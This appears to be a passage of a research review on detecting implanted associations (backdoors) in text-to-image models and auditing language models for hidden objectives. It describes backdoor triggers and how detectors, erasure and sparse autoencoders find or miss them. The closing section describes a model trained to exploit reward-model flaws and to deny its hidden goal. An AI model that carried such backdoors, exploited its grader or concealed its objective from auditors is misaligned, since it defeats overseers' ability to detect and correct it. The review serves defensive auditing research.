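T2IShield may do worse on other implants. In *Backdoor Sentinel*'s tests, T2IShield's covariance classifier had an AUC of 86% for a LoRA link to a fixed picture but only 50–58% for the invisible character, the sentence and "beautiful dog". The trigger in the celebrity test was a random string, so a useful control would be to enter the same string in a clean model and check whether its maps look unusual there too.

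Braun and colleagues also compared altered models with a clean reference model using WeightWatcher, a tool that calculates statistics about the size and structure of each weight matrix. The cross-attention links stood out most, because a direct calculation had changed those matrices abruptly. Links in the text encoder or throughout the U-Net came from many small training steps and were harder to spot.

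The two checks partly complement each other. Comparing weights works best on the cross-attention links, while the maps can reveal at least some of the links throughout the U-Net. An auditor should compare the weights before erasing anything, because erasure also changes them.

In Stable Diffusion v2.1, ESD normally reduced the recognition rate for a celebrity's name to 13%, but the rate stayed at 56% when a link had been implanted in the text encoder. The researchers suggest that this poor result could be a sign of tampering. An auditor would need to know how well the same erasure works on a clean model, and erasure could also fail for many other reasons.

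### Implanted links as a test of erasure

Braun and colleagues propose that developers of erasure methods implant a trigger for a concept, erase the concept, and check whether the trigger still produces it. They argue that this can distinguish methods that remove a concept from methods that only block the usual ways of asking for it. Lu and colleagues drew much the same distinction, but tested it by searching for inputs that bring the concept back. An implanted trigger makes the test simpler because the developer already has an input that should work.

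The result depends on which links the developer chooses. UCE removed the text encoder links almost completely, but the search for new words could still recover most objects after UCE. A developer who tested UCE only with text encoder links would wrongly conclude that it removes concepts. The test needs links in several places and a check that the model can still draw other things.

A surviving link is also hard to interpret, because implanting it throughout the U-Net changes the network that draws the picture, and the new weights may store some of the celebrity's appearance. Erasure could then have removed what the original model had learned about the celebrity and left only what the implant added. For links made through training pictures, researchers could check this by using a person who was not in the original model's training data. If links to that person survived equally well, researchers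 could infer little from survival about whether erasure had removed what the original model had learned.

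## Sparse autoencoders trained on diffusion models

Every removal method in the last section needed a lead, such as the trigger, the target or a suspicious prompt, but a sparse autoencoder can start without one. This network represents a model's internal activity using a few features at a time from a large dictionary, which it learns from that activity alone. If one feature represented an implanted kingfisher, an auditor might find it without knowing to look for one. So far, researchers have mostly used these dictionaries to study or remove concepts they could already name.

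### How the dictionary forms

Single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents far more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these combinations. It takes a vector x of the model's activity and calculates

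z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The first line, the encoder, turns x into a much longer list z with one number per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds the activity by adding up feature vectors, which are the columns of W_dec, in the amounts given by z. The two matrices and the offsets b_pre and b_enc come from training. *CASL* (2026), which applies the method to a diffusion U-Net, uses the loss in its simplest form:

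L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activity, so most features stay at zero.

Suppose x is (3, 4), the offsets are zero and λ is 0.1. With the feature vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), a perfect reconstruction needs activities of 3 and 4, and the loss is 0.7. A single feature with the vector (0.6, 0.8) gives the same reconstruction with an activity of 5, and the loss is 0.5. Training favours giving kingfishers their own feature if they often produce this pattern, but a feature for a pattern that almost never occurs in the training data would reduce the training loss very little.

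The three main studies below use a variant called TopK. It keeps only the k most active features and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need the second term.

### Switching features on and off in SDXL Turbo

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that needs only one to four denoising steps. The prompt enters its U-Net through 11 transformer blocks, and the researchers chose the four that affected the picture most. Each block adds an update to the activity at every position of a 16 × 16 grid. They recorded these updates for 1.5 million captions, which gave 384 million vectors per block. Each autoencoder had 5,120 features, and the best version allowed 160 of them to be active at a time.

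To interpret a feature, the researchers looked at pictures in which it was highly active and at how adding it changed other pictures. The four blocks seemed to have different roles. Block down.2.1, in the first half of the U-Net, affected composition. In the second half, up.0.0 added details and up.0.1 added colours, textures and style. The role of the middle block remained unclear.

A feature that is active wherever there is a bird may only accompany the bird. To test whether features affect the picture, Surkov and colleagues changed a block's update ΔD at chosen positions:

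ΔD′ = ΔD + A f

Here f is the feature's vector and A is the strength of the change, positive to switch the feature on and negative to switch it off.

The researchers then tried this on 296 pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" in one and "bunny" in the other. A segmentation model outlined the pig and the bunny. They took the features most specific to one animal, added them while the model drew the other, and subtracted some of the second animal's features. They measured how well the result matched the new prompt and how much it differed from the original picture. In eight of nine kinds of edit, using features gave a better trade-off between the two than using single neurons or copying over all of the activity. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often just moved to another part of the picture.

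Copying all of the activity also worked well, so the dictionary's main benefit was finer control. The results only partly supported the block roles. Features from down.2.1 had strong effects when the researchers added them by hand, but the test rarely selected them, perhaps because the paired prompts already shared most of their composition.

The dictionaries also worked without retraining in SDXL itself, which takes many more steps. This suggests auditors might be able to reuse a clean model's dictionary on a fine-tuned version. For FLUX.1 [schnell], the researchers trained a separate dictionary and showed a few successful edits.

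### When an object or a style appears

A one-step model can't show how concepts develop during denoising. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained separate dictionaries for the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion v1.4.

To label the features automatically, they generated pictures from 40,000 captions and used vision models to name and outline the objects in each picture. A feature received an object's name if the area where the feature was active overlapped enough with the object's outline. They then predicted a picture's layout by comparing the labels of the features active at each position with the nouns in the prompt.

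At the first step, the predicted outlines overlapped with the real ones by about 26%, although the model's estimate of the finished picture was still a shapeless blur. That is a rough match, since outlining the whole image scored 21% when Tang and colleagues tested attention maps on other prompts. The predicted outlines improved by the middle of the run and changed little after that.

The researchers also added features at different stages. They tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture, and they separately added style features, such as one for cartoons, to the whole picture.

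| Stage | Object feature in one quarter | Style feature everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Early | The object moves there | The composition changes, but the style doesn't appear |
| Middle | The layout stays the same, with some distortion | The style appears and the layout stays the same |
| Final | Small local changes | Small changes in texture |

In one middle-stage example, adding the book feature turned a teacup into a book but didn't move the large book already in the picture. An auditor should therefore probably intervene early to study an implanted object and around the middle to study an implanted style.

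A feature could be important even if editing it had only a weak effect. The early edits worked consistently only at high strength. Tinaz and colleagues attribute this partly to the U-Net's skip connections, which carry information from the first half of the network directly to the second, bypassing the edited block.

### SAeUron and the removal of named concepts

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, used sparse autoencoders for concept erasure. Their method leaves the model's weights alone and suppresses a concept's features while the model generates a picture. To choose the features for a concept c, it compares activity on prompts with the concept (D_c) and without it (D_¬c):

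score(i) = μᵢ(D_c) / Σⱼ μⱼ(D_c) − μᵢ(D_¬c) / Σⱼ μⱼ(D_¬c)

where μᵢ is the average activity of feature i at a given denoising step and the sums run over all features. Suppose a feature averages 3 out of a total of 60 on prompts about dogs, and 0.2 out of 50 on other prompts. Its score is 0.05 − 0.004 = 0.046. A more active feature with 6 out of 60 on dogs and 5 out of 50 elsewhere scores 0, because it isn't specific to dogs.

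SAeUron needed one feature to remove each style and about two, on average, to remove each object. Whenever a chosen feature is more active than usual, SAeUron replaces its activity a with γμᵢ(D_c)a, where γ is negative and μᵢ(D_c) is the feature's average activity on the concept's prompts. For example, if a = 2, μᵢ(D_c) = 3 and γ = −1, the new activity is −6. This pushes the picture away from the concept rather than just switching the feature off.

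The researchers tested SAeUron on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 kinds of object, using a copy of Stable Diffusion v1.5 that the benchmark's creators had fine-tuned on all of them. They trained one dictionary for styles and one for objects, each with 20,480 features. The table shows in what share of pictures a classifier no longer recognised the removed concept, then how often it still recognised other concepts of the same type (style or object) and of the other type. SalUn, another erasure method, fine-tunes only the weights that seem most relevant to the concept.

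| Method | Removing a style | Removing an object |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 95.8% / 99.1% / 99.4% | 78.8% / 95.5% / 95.6% |
| SalUn | 86.3% / 90.4% / 95.1% | 86.9% / 96.4% / 99.6% |
| ESD | 98.6% / 81.0% / 94.0% | 92.2% / 55.8% / 44.2% |
| UCE | 98.4% / 60.2% / 47.7% | 94.3% / 39.4% / 34.7% |

SAeUron removed styles with very little damage to anything else. It removed objects less thoroughly than the other three methods, though ESD and UCE did far more damage.

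When the researchers removed six styles in sequence, SAeUron kept most of the remaining concepts intact, while the other methods increasingly damaged them. They then suppressed 49 of the 50 styles at once, in three random combinations. The classifier failed to recognise the removed styles in 99.3% of pictures and still recognised the remaining one in 96.7%.

Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron with UnlearnDiffAtk, a program that searches for a few extra tokens that make an erased concept reappear. The attack hardly weakened SAeUron's removal of styles but appeared to greatly weaken its removal of objects.

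Cywiński and Deja argue that most of these recoveries aren't real. SAeUron often leaves no recognisable object in the picture, but the classifier must still assign one of its 20 labels, and the program stops as soon as that label is the erased object. If each of the program's 40 attempts were an independent 1-in-20 guess, it would succeed by luck 87% of the time. The attempts aren't independent, so the true figure is probably lower. The pictures' CLIP similarity to the object's name rose only from 0.233 to 0.240 after successful attacks, which supports the argument.

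These tests covered only prompts. The weights still contain everything the model learned about the concept, and anyone who has them can run the model without the autoencoder.

### Features that detect better than they control

Negative feature activations can also damage the image. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues found in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) that SAeUron pushes the U-Net's activations outside their normal range. When they tried to remove horses, strong suppression caused severe visual flaws, while weaker suppression didn't fully remove them.

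They kept the features as detectors but changed the repair. Wherever a horse feature is active, their method replaces that patch's activity with activity from a patch of the same picture where the feature is inactive. This gave cleaner pictures and raised the average UnlearnCanvas score for object removal to as much as 95.3%. On the lantern model, a similar repair might remove the kingfisher, but it would fill the gap with more table or background rather than restore the lantern.

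### Looking for an association nobody has named

SAeUron's score requires prompts with and without a named concept. An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular concept can't supply those prompts and would have to search the autoencoder's dictionary of features.

The dictionary may not contain the right feature. Cywiński and Deja trained a dictionary on pictures in only 25 of the 50 styles that the diffusion model could draw. Suppressing a style worked in 99.8% of pictures for those 25 styles but in only 51% for the others. The partial success probably reflects brushwork and colours that the styles share. An implant triggered by an arbitrary character may have much less in common with the training data. For a separate test on nudity, they added the prompts "naked man" and "naked woman" to 30,000 ordinary captions so that the dictionary would learn the relevant features. *PEAK* (2026) similarly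 adds prompts about common objects and styles to broaden its dictionary, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't choose prompts for it.

Even well-trained dictionaries don't capture all of a model's activity. SAeUron's two dictionaries leave 18% and 20% of the variance unexplained, and the signal from a rare trigger could be in that remainder. SAeUron passes the remainder on to the next block unchanged, so suppressing features wouldn't affect a signal there.

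The lantern link is an easier case, because ordinary captions mention both lanterns and birds. The auditor would then have to choose among thousands of features. Surkov and colleagues' demonstration site, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, has more than 20,000 for four blocks of one model. Automatic labels help, but the vision models that Tinaz and colleagues used can name only objects they recognise in a picture. The researchers chose their style features partly by looking through example pictures.

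A feature labelled "bird" is normal, and becomes suspicious only when it is active for an unrelated prompt, such as one about a lantern. An auditor could run many ordinary captions through the model and list the active features whose labels match nothing in the prompt. The list would also include associations that nobody implanted, such as the wheelchairs that Stable Diffusion adds to pictures of disabled people. If 1% of 20,000 features were mismatched in this way, the auditor would have 200 to investigate. Running the same captions through a clean reference model should shorten the list considerably.

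Finding the bird feature still wouldn't identify the trigger, since the feature may respond the same way to "a kingfisher on a branch" and "a lantern on a wooden table". If the link is in the text encoder, the U-Net receives much the same vectors for both prompts, and a dictionary trained on the U-Net may show no sign of the lantern. An auditor would also need a dictionary for the text encoder. If the link is in the U-Net, the auditor would have to trace the bird feature back to the word. The feature tracing by Mazur and colleagues might help in newer models.

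A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that applied sparse autoencoders to an image model with an implanted association. Existing detectors use other signals. For example, Li and colleagues measure responses to changes in attention, and *Efficient Input-Level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* looks for tokens that cause large changes in ordinary neurons early in generation.

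Researchers have tried the approach on language models and met the same difficulties. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) finds the relevant features by running the same triggering prompts through a clean model and an altered one, so the investigator must already have such prompts. *LLM Forensics* (2026) warns that a feature that flags a trigger may not be the one that causes the behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known behaviour and looked for an unknown trigger, as an auditor of the lantern model would need to. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028, and have since stopped this work.

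A direct test on an image model would take fairly little computing time, since SAeUron's dictionaries took 28 and 59 hours to train on a single graphics card. Researchers could train two dictionaries on the lantern model, one with captions that mention lanterns and one without, and give them to people who don't know what the implant is. The number who name the lantern, the kingfisher or both would show how much of the difficulty comes from features missing from the dictionaries and how much from searching through them.

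## Checking shared image models for a concept added by fine-tuning

An auditor who suspects that a model was fine-tuned on a specific concept doesn't have to search a dictionary of features. Suppose a film company wants to know whether a LoRA on a public sharing site can generate one of its characters. The company has plenty of pictures of the character, but it doesn't know which trigger word the LoRA's creator chose.

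Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *What Lurks Within?*, developed a test for this situation, PAIA (Prompt-Agnostic Image-Free Auditing), which needs neither the trigger nor any generated images. Most of the 100,200 LoRA descriptions they examined on Civitai, a popular sharing site, listed no trigger word, and some listed made-up words such as "ohwx" and "sks" that don't describe the picture.

### Guessing the prompt

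The obvious way to check a model is to write prompts, generate pictures and run a classifier on the pictures. Yuan and colleagues tried this on versions of Stable Diffusion v1.5 that they had fine-tuned on celebrities. In the simplest approach, they used an automatic caption of a photograph of the celebrity as the prompt. They also tried two programs that search for a prompt: UnlearnDiffAtk, which Cywiński and Deja had used to test SAeUron, and PEZ, which adjusts the vectors of a prompt and repeatedly moves them to the nearest real tokens.

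| Method | Celebrity found when present | False alarms | Time per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption and classifier | 6% | 0% | 75 s |
| PEZ and classifier | 76% | 26% | 1,162 s |
| UnlearnDiffAtk and classifier | 92% | 76% | 2,010 s |
| PAIA | 94% | 10% | 54 s, or 483 s for the first concept |

The paper reports accuracy and recall. We can calculate the false alarm rates from these if we assume that half of the checks involved a celebrity the model had learned. This assumption fits the reported precision.

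Captions rarely worked because they didn't contain the trigger. The searches gave false positives because they kept changing the prompt until the classifier reported the celebrity, even in models that had never trained on that person. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers, which learn from photographs and often misjudge generated pictures. Another possible reason is that Stable Diffusion v1.5 can already draw many famous people, so a long search may find one that nobody added.

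### Comparing the errors of two models

PAIA reuses the guessing exercise from diffusion training. It takes a picture of the suspected concept, adds a known amount of noise, and asks both the suspect model and the clean reference model to predict that noise. It then calculates

difference = ‖ε_W′(z_t, p) − ε‖² − ‖ε_W(z_t, p) − ε‖²

where ε is the added noise, z_t is the noisy picture, p is the prompt's text vectors, and W′ and W are the weights of the suspect and clean models. A model that has trained on a character should be better at removing noise from pictures of that character. For example, if the clean model's error is 0.20 and the suspect's is 0.15, the difference is −0.05. On an unrelated picture the errors might be 0.20 and 0.21, a difference of 0.01.

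The clean reference model is necessary because some pictures are harder to denoise than others for any model. A crowd scene is harder than a cartoon on a white background, so the suspect model's error alone might depend more on the picture than on the fine-tuning. With a LoRA, the reference is usually available because the LoRA only works together with the original model.

PAIA still needs a prompt, and it uses an automatic caption without the trigger. This is a problem at high noise levels, where the prompt has the most influence. The difference is also most informative there, because the early denoising steps determine the structure of the picture. In the noisier half of the process, Yuan and colleagues therefore run the suspect model with the clean model's cross-attention weights and keep its other fine-tuned weights, which are mainly in self-attention. In the less noisy half, they use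 all of the suspect model's weights.

To show that the prompt matters less in that second half, they calculated how the output of cross-attention changes with the text vectors. Part of the answer depends on the matrix

diag(s) − ssᵀ

where s lists the attention weights at one image position. With two tokens weighted 0.5 and 0.5, every entry in this matrix has a size of 0.25. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, every entry is about 0.01. A position that draws almost entirely on one token therefore hardly changes its weights when the prompt changes.

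In the paper's measurements, attention became increasingly concentrated on the marker that opens the prompt. CLIP's text encoder works from left to right, so this marker has the same vector in every prompt and carries no information about the words. The paper's proof shows only that the prompt's influence has an upper limit, so the claim that this influence fades depends on the measurements. The most direct evidence is that automatic captions worked about as well as the original training prompts, and random phrases or an empty prompt did only slightly worse.

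Finally, PAIA decides which differences are unusual. It calculates them at several noise levels for about a hundred pictures of unrelated subjects, then fits an outlier detector called Isolation Forest to find their normal range. Next, it calculates the differences in the same way for about ten pictures of the suspected concept. If those differences fall outside the normal range, PAIA reports that the model has learned the concept.

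PAIA's accuracy depends heavily on its outlier detector. When the researchers replaced Isolation Forest with a Gaussian mixture model, accuracy on the celebrity models fell from 92% to 53% because PAIA flagged nearly everything.

### Results on test models and community models

The researchers fine-tuned 320 models of their own, covering 50 celebrities and 10 cartoon characters. Accuracy was 92% for both groups when each model had learned one concept with an ordinary trigger, and changed little when a model had learned two or three.

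The first version of the paper, from April 2025, also covers 690 popular LoRAs from Civitai. The researchers checked each one with ten pictures of its concept and ten unrelated pictures. The error counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Category | Models | Concepts missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 174 | 12 | 9 | 94.0% |
| Cartoons | 145 | 5 | 4 | 96.9% |
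| Video games | 192 | 5 | 11 | 95.8% |
| Films | 179 | 11 | 15 | 92.7% |
| All | 690 | 33 | 39 | 94.8% |

Many of the errors involved closely related concepts, such as different characters from *Star Wars*. This could be a nuisance for a film company that wants to know exactly which character a model can draw.

Yuan and colleagues report that PAIA is 18 to 40 times faster than the prompt searches once it has processed the unrelated pictures for a model. For a single concept on the celebrity models, PAIA was about two to four times faster.

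In a test closer to an implanted association, the researchers trained 60 models with trigger words unrelated to the celebrity or character. PAIA found the concept every time, with false alarm rates of 12% for celebrities and 16% for cartoon characters. However, these links were not well hidden. The simple caption check found the celebrity in 60% of these models, compared with 6% of those with ordinary triggers, so the celebrity often appeared without the trigger.

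The April 2025 version doesn't cover models whose creators deliberately try to evade an audit, and leaves them to future work. Its results therefore apply to models that people share carelessly or describe badly, and we can't assume the results hold for a model made by someone who knows how PAIA works.

### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a link

PAIA gives a yes-or-no result for a concept that the auditor supplies. It can't find a concept on its own, and a "yes" doesn't identify the trigger. An auditor with no specific concept in mind could run it on a long list, but the false alarms would add up quickly.

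Suppose the list has 1,000 concepts and the false alarm rate is 1%. A clean model would then produce about

1,000 × 0.01 = 10

false alarms. If a model had learned one concept on the list and PAIA found it, that concept would be one of about 11 on the auditor's desk. If the checks were independent, a clean model would have only a 0.004% chance of passing all of them.

The measured false alarm rate was 5.7% (39 in 690 checks), which would mean about 57 false alarms for each clean model. The true number would depend on the list, since concepts similar to the LoRA's real subject are more likely to cause false alarms. To get only one false alarm for every ten clean models, PAIA would need a rate of 0.01%, and 690 checks are far too few to measure a rate that low. Checking the full list would also take about 15 hours per model, at 54 seconds per concept.

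PAIA is much better suited to short lists. At the measured rate, a company that checks ten characters could expect about 0.6 false alarms per clean model, few enough to follow up by hand.

Even a list that included kingfishers might not expose the lantern link. PAIA detects when fine-tuning has made a model better at depicting something, but Stable Diffusion can already draw kingfishers, and the implant may only change when it draws them. If the link is in the text encoder, the two U-Nets are identical, and a caption without the trigger gives them nearly the same text vectors, so PAIA should find almost no difference. If the link is only in the cross-attention matrices, PAIA replaces those matrices with clean ones in the noisier half, so the difference there is zero. It keeps the altered matrices in the other half, but they should behave almost normally without the trigger. PAIA would have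 a better chance if someone had implanted the link by training a LoRA on many pictures of kingfishers.

### Counting what appears in the pictures

An auditor can also start by looking for anything unexpected in the pictures. Abdel Magid and colleagues did this with Concept2Concept, the method behind the wheelchair result. It counts the objects that a detector finds and records which ones appear together. It needs only black-box access, and the researchers also tried it on ten pictures from ChatGPT.

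To separate objects that appear everywhere from those that depend on certain prompts, the method calculates

CV(c) = σ_c / P(c)

where P(c) is the share of all pictures that contain object c, and σ_c is the standard deviation of that share from prompt to prompt. Suppose an auditor tries ten prompts, and only the one that mentions a lantern produces kingfishers, but does so every time. Then P is 0.1, σ is 0.3 and CV is 3. An object in every picture has a CV of 0. A high value therefore points to a possible trigger, and the auditor can look up the prompts responsible.

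Concept2Concept found some associations that nobody had listed beforehand. In one case, the researchers examined a set of pictures that Stable Diffusion v1.4 had made from ImageNet's 1,000 class names. They noticed that dreadlocks often appeared with beanies, masks and skis, and traced this to several classes whose pictures showed the wrong thing. "Turnstile" produced pictures of a band called Turnstile instead of a gate, and "redbone", a breed of dog, produced people.

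They also examined Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of prompts and pictures used to train image models to match people's preferences. It contained sexualised pictures, including child sexual abuse material, and some prompts had produced nudity that the user hadn't requested. The dataset's creators took it offline after the researchers reported this to them.

The method can miss an association if the prompts rarely mention the trigger or the detector can't recognise its effect. It ignores objects below a minimum frequency, so if only one prompt in 1,000 mentioned a lantern, kingfishers would appear in about 0.1% of pictures and could easily fall below the cutoff. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that their detector doesn't capture artistic styles, so a trigger that turned pictures into watercolours would probably go unnoticed.

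### Describing where two models differ

An auditor can't tell from a count of objects which associations are new. Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) compare two models in *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*. Their method, CompCon, is meant to describe what appears more often in one model's pictures and which kinds of prompt cause it.

CompCon gives both models the same prompts and shows the pictures to GPT-4o, which can read images. GPT-4o suggests visual differences, such as "flames", and CLIP checks each one on a larger set of prompts. A prompt counts as diverging if the first model's pictures match "flames" well enough and match it better than the second model's pictures by a set margin.

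GPT-4o next compares the diverging prompts with the others and describes what the diverging ones have in common, for example "strong emotions". It then writes 25 new prompts that fit the description without mentioning flames, and both models generate images from them. The larger the share of these prompts that diverge, the better the description. CompCon adds the results to its collection, revises the description and repeats the process.

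The researchers found that, compared with SDXL-Lightning, a fast version of SDXL, PixArt-α tended to add flames to prompts about strong emotions and wet streets to prompts about bleak or lonely city scenes. For wet streets, the share of new prompts that diverged rose from 8% in the first round to 52% in the last. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew more African American people for prompts about jobs in the media. OpenBias, which examines one model at a time, did not find the flames or wet streets on the same prompts, which suggests that comparing with a second model helps.

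The descriptions can still miss the real cause. In one case, CompCon's description was that the diverging prompts gave feelings to lifeless objects. Most of the prompts were also alliterative, such as "horrified hamburger" and "nervous notebook", which the description didn't mention. The researchers suspect GPT-4o copied this pattern from earlier prompts. An auditor would have to test prompts with only one of the two properties to learn which one mattered.

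*So What's the Vibe?* (Dunlap, 2026) also describes VisDiff, an earlier method that compares two sets of images without looking for the prompts responsible. VisDiff found that Stable Diffusion v2's images had more vivid, contrasting colours than v1's and more often showed artworks on stands or in frames. Differences like these would distract an auditor looking for a hidden link.

### How close this comes to a blind audit

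In a blind audit, the auditor would receive an image model with an implanted association without knowing the trigger or target. None of these three studies includes a blind audit, but Dunlap and colleagues ran a similar test for CompCon. They invented 60 associations, such as venetian blinds in small dining rooms, and simulated each one using only Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. For this example, they generated one set of pictures from ordinary prompts and another from the same prompts with the blinds added. CompCon had to identify both the blinds and the kind of prompt that produced them.

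GPT-4o scored each answer as 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for a miss.

| Method | Visual difference, first answer | Visual difference, best of five | Type of prompt, first answer | Type of prompt, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCon | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| VisDiff | 0.47 | 0.62 | – | – |
| Language model with captions only | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

For the dining rooms, CompCon returned "striped window blinds" and described the prompts as about cosy, compact spaces. These are good results for a method that starts without a named concept, and they cover the task that PAIA leaves to the auditor.

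However, the test made the associations easy to encounter. Each affected 50 of 250 prompts, or 20%, while a real trigger might be a rare word. CompCon looks for differences by showing GPT-4o the pictures from 50 prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 contained the trigger, the chance that any of those 50 did would be only about 5%.

The next step would also be a problem, because CompCon ranks each difference by the share of prompts that show it. A trigger in one prompt out of 1,000 would score about 0.1%. When the researchers inserted random visual differences that weren't real, some scored as high as 1%, so the kingfisher would rank below some of them.

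An auditor could have a better chance by comparing the suspect model with its clean reference and giving each of the 50,000 tokens its own prompt. With three pictures per prompt from each model, the auditor would need about 300,000 pictures and would probably still miss a phrase such as "beautiful cat".

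## Audits of language models with implanted hidden objectives

Unlike the image studies, research on language models includes blind audits. The implant is usually a tendency that affects many conversations, so the auditors have to work out what the model does and, ideally, why. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues turned the auditing game that began at OpenAI into a full experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it.

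### Training a model to please its grader

Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second network that scores the chatbot's answers in place of a human judge. A chatbot can earn higher scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Marks and colleagues wanted a chatbot that would learn which behaviors reward models score highly and adopt them even when users would not want it to.

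The researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish, and marking down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They first trained the model on AI-written blog posts, memos and paper abstracts that described these flaws. Many of these documents cited a fictional University of Oxford study. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the flaws and held out the other five.

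One of the 47 flaws was that reward models give extremely low scores to any answer admitting that such flaws affect a chatbot's behaviour. The training also included questions designed to make the model reveal its objective. After training, the model usually denied having a hidden goal when asked.

### Evidence that the behaviour is an objective

Under Marks and colleagues' definition, a model's behaviour counts as an objective only if it extends to settings absent from training. A model that puts chocolate in every recipe, for example, may have learned only that habit and not apply it more widely. The definition concerns only behaviour, so the model need not represent the goal internally.

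They therefore tested the five flaws that the model had read about but had never received a reward for exploiting. For each flaw, they calculated

exploitation rate = answers that exploit the flaw / answers that could have exploited it

If 40 answers contain a recipe and 10 of those recipes inappropriately include chocolate, the rate is 25%. The documents alone left the rates close to those of the original Claude 3.5 Haiku. After the researchers rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the flaws, the rates rose substantially for those 47 and for the other five.

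The researchers repeated the training without the documents about reward models, to test whether practising 47 odd habits simply makes a model odd in general. The resulting models showed much less of the behaviour, so what the original model had read in those documents mattered.

In another test, the model learned of a new flaw only from the prompt. It received several news articles, one of which reported that reward models like blocks of computer code even where they serve no purpose. It then had to answer a question about a different article, such as one on solar panels, and sometimes put a needless code block in its answer. A suggestible model might copy any preference it had just read about, so the researchers also tried articles that attributed the preferences to four other groups, such as mathematicians. They calculated

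score = rate for reward models − average rate for the other groups

For example, rates of 30% and 10% would give a score of 20 percentage points. The score was near zero for the original model and for the one trained only on the documents, and it rose during the later training.

This is the stronger of the two tests because a fixed list of habits could not include a preference the model had only just read about. It supports the view that the separate behaviours have a common cause, though the model may also have other objectives.

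Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B, a model with downloadable weights. Their model also exploited flaws held back from training, but a version trained with a simpler method did not. Researchers therefore have to check that they have implanted an objective before auditing for it.

### Four teams and one model

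The teams had about a day to look for concerning behaviour. The researchers then pointed out that the model tended to end its poems with a verse about the poem itself, and gave the teams up to two more days to explain why. This behaviour came from one of the five held-back flaws, so the examples used to reward the model didn't include that flaw. To succeed, a team had to trace the behaviour to the supposed flaws of reward models and list more than 90% of those flaws.

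Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data. The samples included 4.5 million text sequences, about 450 of which (0.01%) were the invented documents. The fourth team could only send the model messages. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model knew about the flaws.

| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Working hours | Total researcher-hours |
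|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | A feature for flaws in reward models | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Odd behaviours, then a similar feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data only | Answers with prewritten openings, then a keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Messages only | Did not find the objective | Over 14 | Over 70 |

The researchers had planned a single team with sparse autoencoders, but one member, in New York, solved the game before most of the others, in California, were awake, so Team 1 was really one person. This auditor gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at the features active on the final full stop. After going through almost 200 features, the auditor found one that was most active on the invented documents. The auditor would have found it much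 sooner by looking at the word "behaviors" instead.

The rest of that group became Team 2. They chatted with the model, listed its oddities and found a feature that was active when it abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend a film. Related features led them to 44 training conversations, out of 70,000, that still contained a tag for hidden notes. The researchers had meant to remove this tag. Team 2 used it to get the model to reveal more behaviours, then wrote a prompt listing everything they had found. The eighth most active feature on that prompt was about flaws in reward models.

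Team 3 relied on prefilling, or writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue. One of their openings presented the answer as private notes and ended with "I should remember not to mention". They noticed references to reward models and an Oxford study among hundreds of continuations. They were about to search the training data for those terms when a search for a fictional person's name led them to one of the documents. That search worked only because the AI that wrote the documents kept reusing the same few names.

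Team 4 identified less than 15% of the behaviours. They noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, a tendency to please, but without the data they couldn't rule out that someone had trained each quirk directly. They could have found the answer by asking the model about the Oxford study by name, since it would then describe the flaws in detail.

Team 3 had permission to examine the weights but never did, so the main difference between it and Team 4 was access to the training data. Team 4 also came from outside Anthropic and had only one day for the second part. The four teams differed in size and background, so the times in the table can't be used to rank the methods.

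### What the sparse autoencoders added

Marks and colleagues then studied eight techniques without blinding, so they knew what each one should find.

| Technique | Result |
|---|---|
| Keyword search of the training data | Worked for a few terms, such as "AI model", but usually failed for descriptions of the flaws |
| Search by meaning | Often worked for descriptions of behaviours, rarely for examples of them |
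| Prefilling | 11% of answers mentioned reward models or the training that uses them, and 16% described particular behaviours |
| Having the model write as someone other than the assistant | Revealed the flaws in 1.2% of conversations when it wrote the user's lines, and in 11.4% of passages when it wrote about the assistant |
| Features active on a prompt | Worked for descriptions and for examples |
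| Features that cause a behaviour | Worked, but only with settings that an auditor might not think to try |
| Features active when the assistant begins to answer | Two of 83 features concerned flaws in reward models |
| Adding noise to the internal activity | Revealed the objective less than 1% of the time |

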